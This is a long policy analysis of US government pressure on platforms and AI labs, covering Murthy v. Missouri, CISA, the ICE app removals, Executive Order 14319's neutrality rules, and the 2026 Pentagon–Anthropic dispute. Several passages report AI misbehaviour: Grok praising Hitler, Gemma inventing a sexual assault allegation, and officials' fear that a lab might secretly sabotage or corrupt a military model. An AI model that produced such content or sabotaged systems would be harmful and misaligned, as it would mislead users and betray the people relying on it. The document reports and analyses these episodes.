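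The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) describes several kinds of contact between federal officials and platforms. White House officials pressed Facebook, and to a lesser extent Twitter and YouTube, over posts that discouraged vaccination. They questioned the companies closely about their policies and pushed for removals. In public, they raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. The surgeon general urged platforms to redesign their algorithms and penalise repeat offenders. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent the companies examples of false claims, and the companies often asked it to check other claims.

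The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) dealt with elections. Before the 2020 vote, the FBI warned platforms that Russia might leak hacked documents, and some then banned hacked material.

In July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, a federal trial judge in Louisiana, found that officials had probably coerced or "significantly encouraged" the platforms, to the point that the platforms' decisions counted as the government's own. He barred many agencies and officials from urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, narrowed his order but agreed with much of his reasoning. It thought the White House, the surgeon general's office and the FBI had probably coerced the platforms, while the CDC and CISA had only encouraged them.

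The Supreme Court reversed this decision 6-3 in June 2024, without deciding whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the right to bring the case. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could fix. These plaintiffs wanted to stop future pressure, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them because of something one of these officials did.

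Barrett found little evidence connecting the officials to the restriction of particular posts. Platforms had refused some of the officials' requests. Facebook had expanded its rules on COVID misinformation in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it about them, and each of the doctors first faced restrictions in 2020, also before the relevant contacts. Jill Hines, the activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had been reducing the reach of her pages since October 2020. By the time she sued, the officials' messages about COVID had become infrequent, so she could not show that they were likely to harm her again.

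Barrett also thought many of the trial court's findings were clearly wrong. For example, Doughty had written that Twitter set up a streamlined process for "censorship requests" from the White House. In the exchange he cited, an official reported an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter told the official about a portal for reporting similar problems.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, focused on Hines, Facebook and the White House. He argued that Facebook had unusual reasons to fear the president because it depended on Section 230, was vulnerable to antitrust suits, and needed American diplomats to settle a dispute with Europe over data transfers. In July 2021 Biden said platforms were "killing people", and Facebook asked the surgeon general that same day what the White House expected of it. Within weeks it tightened its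 policies in ways that Alito thought applied to Hines's pages.

Alito answered the standing argument by citing an earlier census case, in which New York needed to show only that a citizenship question would predictably keep some households from responding, without identifying which ones. He also thought it silly to assume that threats lost their force once officials stopped repeating them. He warned that officials would learn from the ruling that a sophisticated enough campaign of coercion "may get by".

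### How the case ended

The case went back to Doughty, who allowed the plaintiffs to seek more evidence on standing. On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order condemning the previous administration's pressure on platforms. Two of the doctors left the case because they had taken government jobs, one of them as director of the National Institutes of Health. In March 2026 the remaining plaintiffs and the administration agreed to settle.

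*Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, presented the settlement as a finding that the government had censored Americans. Schmitt had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general. But under the *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, the agreement is not an admission on any issue of fact or law unless its text says so explicitly. For ten years, it bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening five named platforms with punishment for carrying protected speech, and from directing or vetoing the platforms' moderation decisions. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. If an agency breaks the agreement, the court can do little more than order it to retract what it said.

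The enforceable part of the agreement covers neither the White House nor the FBI, though the Fifth Circuit had found that both probably coerced platforms. The agreement also lets the government investigate threats to national security. That exception is reasonable, but officials who oversee AI labs would usually give national security as their reason for contacting a company.

Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* calls the settlement a manufactured win in a case the plaintiffs had lost. The Brownstone Institute, which shares many of the plaintiffs' views on COVID policy, dismissed its concessions as "decorative", while the law professor Eugene Volokh saw a victory of sorts, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). Techdirt seems closer to the truth, since the two sides negotiating the terms already agreed about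 what had happened.

### Why the effect of pressure is hard to prove

Officials can change what a platform removes without any single user being able to prove that the pressure affected them. In a hypothetical example, a platform would remove 300 of every 1,000 posts on a subject under its own rules, and pressure raises this to 400. If nothing distinguishes the 100 extra posts from the rest, each of the 400 users can show only a one-in-four chance that officials were responsible, which is too low to call likely.

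The companies' own accounts do not make clear how much government pressure affected their decisions. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, told the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressured his staff for months. He called the pressure wrong, but also said that the decisions to remove content had been the company's own. In an email that Alito quoted, a Facebook executive linked removals to pressure more directly, explaining that the company had removed posts saying COVID came from a laboratory because it was "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". Because the executive also mentioned "others", it is hard to say how much the administration contributed.

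A lab could offer more innocent explanations than Facebook could, because each retraining may change a model's answers on many subjects at once. Its users would also be in a weaker legal position than Hines was, because they would be complaining about what they heard rather than the removal of something they had said. In *Murthy*, the Supreme Court rejected a broad "right to listen" and required a concrete and specific connection between the listener and the speaker. The lab might therefore have the best chance of suing, but it would have given in to keep officials happy.

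### CISA's election work

CISA's part in these events most resembles security oversight of an AI lab, because the agency began with a security job and later passed on complaints about speech. Congress created it in 2018 to protect vital systems, including voting systems, from physical and digital attack. False claims about voting can also disrupt an election. By 2020, during Trump's first term, CISA was forwarding reports of such claims, many from state and local election officials, to the platforms. It called this practice "switchboarding".

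In 2021 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that the most critical infrastructure was "our cognitive infrastructure". She was talking about helping people resist false information, which is a sensible aim. But if people's beliefs are a kind of infrastructure, an agency that protects infrastructure could treat almost any influential falsehood as part of its job.

In 2023, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused CISA of working with technology companies and outside researchers to censor Americans. The Fifth Circuit went less far, finding that CISA had significantly encouraged the platforms' moderation decisions but had not coerced them.

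CISA's defenders reply that it passed on information and left the decision to the companies. In its messages, CISA typically told companies that it would neither reward nor punish them for how they handled a report. It had no power to regulate social media, and it stopped forwarding reports in mid-2022. One plaintiff, the website owner Jim Hoft, found an article from his site on a CISA spreadsheet of flagged material. But a private research group had reported the article to Twitter, and the spreadsheet did not show whether Twitter had acted on the report.

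That group, the Election Integrity Partnership, was led by researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington. It reported that platforms acted on 35% of the links it flagged to them in 2020, labelling 21%, removing 13% and hiding 1% behind a warning. An FBI agent, Elvis Chan, testified that platforms took down or restricted about half of the election material the bureau flagged. No comparable public figure seems to exist for the reports CISA forwarded.

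Neither figure measures the effect of pressure, since nobody knows what the platforms would have done if an ordinary user had reported the same posts. A company that removes a false polling date may just be enforcing its own rule. The platforms left 65% of the links alone, which shows that they felt free to ignore the researchers, who had no power over them. The FBI, which does have power over people, got a better response, but it may also have flagged clearer cases.

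The evidence that CISA coerced anyone is weak. The agency could credibly promise not to punish a platform partly because it had little power to do so. A lab would have much less reason to believe the same promise from a security body that also influenced when the lab could release its next model.

The work eventually made CISA a political target. In early 2025, the new administration put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave. That April, Trump ordered an investigation of Christopher Krebs, the director he had fired in 2020 after Krebs vouched for the election's security.

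### Immigration apps and a late-night host

Within nine months of condemning pressure on platforms, the Trump administration was using it against people who tracked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi said Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of agents, after her department demanded it. The same month, Apple removed Eyes Up, an app that stores videos of ICE operations, and Facebook took down a Chicago group for sharing sightings.

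The Facebook group had existed since January and had nearly 100,000 members. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the activist Laura Loomer publicly flagged the group to Bondi and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem. Both later announced that Facebook had removed the group after hearing from the government. Bondi promised to keep working with technology companies to eliminate platforms where "radicals can incite imminent violence" against federal officers, according to Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms* (2026).

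The officials had a security reason, and the danger to agents was real. A gunman had fired on an ICE office in Dallas that September, and officials said he had looked up apps that tracked agents. A rule against sharing agents' live locations might be a safety rule, like one against revealing troop movements. The removal of Eyes Up is much harder to defend on safety grounds, because the app preserved footage of what agents had already done. Apple told the app's developer that it had received "information" from "law enforcement", and cited a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

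The creators of the Chicago group and Eyes Up sued, and in April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso found that they would probably win. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Trump Admin In Battle Over ICE Monitoring Tools* reports that he concluded officials had demanded the removals rather than requested them. According to the Miami Herald, he wrote that the officials' statements were "intimations of a threat", though they might not have been direct threats to prosecute Apple and Facebook.

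Alonso also found that these plaintiffs had standing, despite *Murthy*. In *Murthy*, Facebook had begun restricting Hines before the White House contacted it, whereas in this case the officials publicly took credit for particular removals soon after they happened. Because of this ruling, officials may in future make their demands in private and say nothing about them afterwards.

In a separate case over ICEBlock, the U.S. government (2026) relied on *Murthy* to argue that Apple had "independent incentives to moderate content" and that the plaintiffs had not shown otherwise, although Bondi had publicly used the word "demand". Calvert (2026) points out in *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* that Trump had condemned the same kind of conduct on his first day back in office.

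Alonso's preliminary injunction (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) bars officials from pressuring Facebook or Apple over the group or the app, and it required the officials' lawyers to tell both companies so. But it does not require either company to restore anything, and it came almost seven months after the removals. In August, Alonso refused to dismiss the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*.

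Television companies faced a more open threat in September 2025, after the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks on ABC about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". The commission licenses television stations and reviews their mergers. Nexstar owns many stations that carry ABC's programmes, and it needed the commission's approval for a $6.2 billion takeover. Within hours of Carr's remarks, Nexstar said it would stop showing Kimmel, and ABC then suspended him.

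Nexstar said it had made the decision alone, without talking to the commission. Even if that is true, Carr's remark could have put pressure on its executives, because he made it publicly. The suspension lasted less than a week. Viewers cancelled subscriptions to services owned by ABC's parent, Disney, and even Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, compared Carr's words to a gangster's. The public could react quickly because a missing nightly show is much easier to notice than a change in a chatbot's emphasis.

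### Letters to AI companies

Officials have begun sending similar demands to AI companies. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent. He asked for records of their contacts with the Biden administration, to find out whether it had pressed them to censor lawful speech in AI products.

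Exposing informal government pressure is a proper job for Congress. Alito could quote Facebook's internal emails in his dissent only because Jordan's committee had obtained them. But a company that receives a letter from the committee may abandon work that it could later call censorship, such as efforts to reduce racial bias in a model, even if no official asked for that work.

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots, asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, had put Trump last. He called such answers misleading and suggested that they might break the state's consumer protection law and that the companies could lose their protection under Section 230. He also demanded internal records on how the companies shaped the answers. Two weeks later Trump made political neutrality a condition of federal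 AI contracts, but Bailey was relying on his power to investigate and sue.

The ranking depends on a judgement about which of a president's words and acts matter most, so Bailey was objecting to a viewpoint, though he described the ranking as a simple question of history. He backed his objection with legal threats that his office could carry out. Under the factors in *Vullo*, his letters look more coercive than anything CISA did. At the time, his office was still suing the federal government for pressuring social media companies. There is no public sign that any of the four companies changed an answer because of the letters. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI that September.

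In another letter, sent in late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google that its Gemma model had produced a false sexual assault allegation against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could question it directly, though developers could still use the model in other ways. Google said it had never intended Gemma to answer the public's factual questions.

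Blackburn had good reason to complain, and a rule against making up criminal accusations protects politicians of every party. But she also accused Google of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Outsiders can't tell which complaint Google was responding to, or whether it would have withdrawn the model anyway once it learned how people were using it.

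## What does the 2025 order on politically neutral AI require?

The federal government buys from AI companies as well as overseeing them, so it can require political neutrality in the AI it buys. President Trump did so on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order lets agencies buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if its developer follows two "Unbiased AI Principles".

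### The two principles

The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. As written, it covers false claims that help either party, so it isn't a viewpoint rule.

The principle of ideological neutrality requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order counts unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, and names no dogma of the right. A model that treated systemic racism as the cause of a wage gap might therefore break the rule. The general wording could also cover a model that assumed racism played no part, but the order gives no example of that kind, which makes the rule look like a restriction on one viewpoint.

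The order describes three failures without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made such images for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first two are real defects whatever one thinks of DEI. Google's Gemini produced pictures like those in the first example in early 2024. Google apologised and paused the feature well before the order.

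Two details narrow the neutrality principle. It forbids only judgements that developers encode intentionally, so a political lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text may not count. Vendors can also comply by being open about a model's ideological judgements, for example by disclosing its system prompt, so a progressive chatbot might pass if its developer disclosed that lean.

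New federal contracts for these models must require compliance with both principles. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model. The order let the budget office make exceptions for national security systems, which include military command and intelligence systems.

### The budget office's guidance

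The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summaries of how the model was built and tested, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles.

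An agency may ask for more if its planned use warrants this, especially if the public will use the model. It can request system prompts, descriptions of content filters and the results of political bias tests. It can also ask what the developer changed to satisfy any government other than the federal one, which would include state governments. But agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

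Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. National security systems are exempt, though Vought, the budget director, encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to them where feasible.

The guidance memorandum is much milder than the order's rhetoric. Axios pointed out in *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title. The memorandum repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". It applies to image generators only where practicable, although two of the order's three examples involved images. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that the memorandum forbids no particular model and that many developers already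 publish some of the information it requires.

Under the memorandum, agencies should label the relevant requirements as "material" to payment, which could expose a vendor that misdescribes its model to a suit under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Vendors' disclosures to agencies could help outsiders notice political changes to a model, but the memorandum does not require agencies to publish them.

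### How the contract clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, turned the order into contract language. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), appeared in March 2026 and was harsher than the budget office's guidance. It named DEI again and left out the order's exception for judgements that a user requests or can readily see. Officials could test a model with their own questions without having to show them to the vendor, so a vendor might have lost a contract over a political test it had never seen.

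The June redraft fixed some of this, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Officials would have to tell a vendor in writing what was wrong and give it enough information to respond. Microsoft, Nvidia and the defence software company Palantir still had objections, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA released the final clause at the end of September, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October.

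| Text | Names DEI | Bans encoding ideological judgements | Vendor's share of decommissioning costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, unless users ask for them or can readily see them | All, after a chance to fix the problem |
| Guidance, December 2025 | No | Repeats the order's ban | Leaves this to contracts |
| First draft clause, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, with no exception | Reasonable costs, with no cap |
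| Second draft clause, June 2026 | No | Yes | Capped, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem |
| Final clause, autumn 2026 | No | No | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

On a $2 million order, the final cap would limit the charge to $500,000, which a large lab could easily afford.

The final clause requires vendors only to make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model for accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government can run automated tests for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It can also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed performance problems. An official who disliked a chatbot's politics could therefore suspend its use without giving that as the reason.

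Critics of the drafts were mostly relieved. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and worried that officials could apply it to whatever they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought there was less room for political abuse than before, but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

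### Has anyone lost a contract or changed a model?

There is no well-known case of an agency dropping a vendor for breaking the neutrality principles. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) recounts a dispute between the government and Anthropic shortly before the March draft, but it concerned the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of Anthropic's models, not their political answers.

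Officials also passed up an early chance to apply the principles to a company whose owner was close to the right. In July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. The consumer group Public Citizen and its allies argued that such a chatbot could not meet the order's standards, but in September GSA agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents per agency. No contract rule prevented the deal, because the budget office had not yet issued its guidance. But an administration that considered unreliable answers a serious danger had good reason to wait.

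It is harder to tell whether any developer changed a model because of the order. OpenAI and Anthropic both published work on measuring political bias a few months later, in autumn 2025. They may have wanted to reassure officials, but they also had customers on both sides of politics. Anthropic also said it had trained Claude towards some of the relevant traits since early 2024.

### The government as a buyer

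*Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) traces the order's legal theory to the 1991 Supreme Court case *Rust v. Sullivan*. The government had funded family planning clinics on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. The Court upheld the condition 5–4, because the government could choose what to fund and clinics could still discuss abortion in separate work paid for with other money. By the same reasoning, an agency that wants a neutral chatbot can decline to buy a partisan one.

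The Court limited funding conditions in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* in 2013. Congress had required groups receiving federal money for HIV and AIDS work abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement 6–2, because a group could not hold that belief in its funded work and abandon it when spending its own money. The government may set conditions that define its own programme, but it may not use the funding to control speech outside that programme. Chief Justice John Roberts admitted that the line was hard to draw, since officials can define a programme broadly enough to include almost any condition.

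If an agency wants more cautious political answers from a model that a lab also sells to the public, the lab can write a separate system prompt for federal users without changing the public version. This looks like the situation in *Rust*, because the condition affects only what the government buys.

If the agency objects to how the lab trained the model, the lab would have to maintain a second version or change the answers that everyone gets. This could happen because the order requires agencies to buy models "developed in accordance with" its principles, and the final clause covers training as well as configuration. The lab could argue that the government was using a contract to control its private speech, as in the 2013 case. The government could reply that it was only specifying a product, that the lab need not profess any belief, and that the lab could still sell a different model to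 others. That reply seems strong if a separate version is cheap, and weaker if keeping the contract realistically requires retraining the model for everyone.

If an agency refused to buy a separate federal version of a model until the lab changed its consumer chatbot or published model specification, that demand would be much closer to the condition the Court struck down. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court also held that the First Amendment gave a rubbish haulier some protection against losing a county contract because he had criticised the commissioners. He still had to show that his criticism was the reason. A lab would face the same difficulty if an agency said it had simply found a better model.

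None of these cases removes the commercial pressure. A lab may find it cheaper to make one model that satisfies its most demanding large customer than to maintain two. Users outside government would then get the government's preferred answers, even though no official had asked for that.

### Did the models lean left?

Supporters of the order have a reasonable concern. Federal employees use chatbots to draft letters and look up facts, and taxpayers shouldn't have to buy tools that favour one party. There was also good evidence that models leaned left. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and both Democrats and Republicans noticed the slant. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the slant,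 which suggests that an agency could get much of what it wanted from a system prompt. The Washington Post later found that leading models tended to give neutral or left-leaning answers, according to McMullan and Frazier.

But an answer that people see as slanted can still be accurate, if the facts favour one side. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem in November 2025 by giving models matched requests from opposing political positions and checking whether they helped equally well. It scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. These scores don't show which side got worse treatment, and Anthropic used its own model to grade the responses. All these models are now old, but the results suggest that by late 2025 several companies' models could treat the two sides almost equally on such a test.

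### Who decides what is neutral?

Evidence that a model leans politically, however strong, does not settle who should correct it. An official applying the order could object to an accurate answer. Researchers have sent employers job applications that differ only in the race suggested by the applicant's name, and have often found that employers respond differently. A model that reported this would be following the truth-seeking principle, but an official could call the answer an example of "systemic racism," which is on the order's list, and object to it under the neutrality principle. Under a different president, an official could use the same wording against a model that gave too much space to doubts about climate policy.

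McMullan and Frazier accept that the government may choose what it buys, but they object to mandates on a model's values that change with each administration. They warn that a government that can rewrite one model's constitution today could rewrite the next model's in the opposite direction. Their warning applies less to GSA's final clause, which mostly requires accuracy, than to a rule that names a forbidden ideology. It also applies to a future Democratic administration, which could use the clause's testing powers without amending it.

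### From federal purchases to consumer products

The order said the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately. But on 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy covering consumer products. *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) says a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's answers against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law.

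The FTC approved the proposal 2–0 and aimed it at Colorado's revised AI law, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Colorado had already repealed its original rules, which banned "algorithmic discrimination", Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

Ordinary deception law applies to AI. If a company advertised a chatbot as politically neutral while secretly training it to favour one party, the FTC would have a strong case. Sayyed (2026), commenting for the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that AI products have no exemption. The proposal goes further by treating undisclosed steering as likely deception because people expect accurate answers. Fentonmiller (2026) objected in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* that the proposal identified no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. Noble and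 Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

The proposal doesn't ban any viewpoint outright, because a company might avoid trouble by truthfully disclosing what its model aims to do. It also isn't final, and a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). But the FTC can investigate a lab that sells nothing to the government, and an investigation is expensive even if the company wins.

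The proposal came from a second executive order, signed in December 2025, which also directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. McMullan and Frazier describe the Justice Department's interventions as part of a wider federal effort to dictate models' values. That description fits the purchasing order better than it fits a suit against a state, because developers may be freer if a court strikes down a state's AI rule.

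Legislators have copied the purchasing order too. By August 2026, a similar bill was before Congress and another had passed the Iowa House. A statute would be harder to undo than the budget office's guidance, which a new director could withdraw or allow to expire.

### Political appetite and security posts

The order is strong evidence that a president may want to change the political content of AI models and will say so openly. It is much weaker evidence about what a security director or monitor would do. Officials used the government's purchasing power, which does not depend on having a post inside any lab, and the budget office exempted the national security systems where security agencies do much of their work. M-26-04 also does not cover tests that agencies develop for general use, so it does not assign CAISI to check models for neutrality.

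The separation is incomplete. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House published an AI plan that called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. GSA's clause lets the government test for safety and ideological content in the same assessment, so the official who reads a model's safety results could also see its political ones.

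GSA softened its clause over two rounds of public comment, which drew more than 75 submissions in the summer of 2026 alone. Companies and civil liberties groups could object to the drafts because they could read them, unlike a director's private remarks.

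## What do the security actions against Anthropic show?

In 2026 the federal government twice used security powers against Anthropic. In February and March it banned the company from federal work and labelled it a supply chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. In June it ordered the company to restrict two new models. Nobody has reported that either action concerned Claude's political opinions. But two courts considered whether officials had used a security power in the first case to punish Anthropic for disagreeing with them. The June order also changed what a model would do for the public.

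### From a contract to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Judge Rita Lin set out this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). With both limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

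That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with Americans' data.

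The two sides exchanged polite emails and draft contract language for months while arguing in public. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

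The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also declared that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised that ban.

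The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Because challenges under the two laws go to different courts, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one before Lin in San Francisco and the other at the D.C. Circuit.

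### The government's case

A military cannot safely plan an operation around software if the supplier might object to the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call in real time and ask for permission to make exceptions to their limits. If he described the meeting correctly, an officer facing a fast-moving attack could have had to wait for an executive to answer the phone. Congress and the courts decide what uses of force and surveillance are lawful, and voters can remove the president who gives the orders, but they have no such control over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

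Thayer (2026) made this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

AI makes the problem harder because nobody can fully inspect a large model. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, but a hidden flaw might appear only in a situation the testers did not think of. A commander therefore has to place some trust in the company that trained the model. The government's lawyers also argued that ending the government's own contract with Anthropic would not deal with the risk the company posed as a subcontractor.

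These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy AI from somebody else. Lin agreed that it could, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But those reasons do not explain why the agency that oversees housing finance also had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes trucks for the army should lose the right to use Claude in its accounts department. Calling the limits a veto also overstates them, because they existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

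### What Lin found in the Pentagon's records

Lin temporarily blocked the ban and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims, including its claim that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech.

She relied heavily on the Pentagon's own documents. The whole official justification for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the decision. In it, Michael objected to the contract limits, but he also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Before that memo, the Pentagon had not recorded any supply chain concern about the company.

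Officials' later conduct also counted against the government. On 4 March, two days after Michael described an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract. From April, senior officials discussed how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new cybersecurity model. Lin thought that people who truly feared sabotage would not have acted this way.

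The government also changed its argument about sabotage during the case. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to models once the Pentagon had installed them, and the government did not rebut it. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of defence software could do that, and that only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. She traced that distrust to the company's questions and public criticism.

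She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the law as covering covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

The Pentagon had also skipped several safeguards. Its rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and his letters to the committees mentioned none. Lin held that the government had also violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before the ban.

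These procedural requirements did not stop Hegseth, but they produced a written record that Lin could examine. A phone call like the one about Granite City would not have produced one.

Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no. That gives AI labs reason to worry, since their models discuss the president with the public every day. But Lin did not decide Anthropic's separate claim that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. Her ruling protects a company that criticises the government, but it applies less clearly when an official demands a particular answer from the company's model.

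### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it saw as a contained financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

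At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted. Both suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify treating the company as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin later concluded that the unpredictability could not justify this, because every large model has it.

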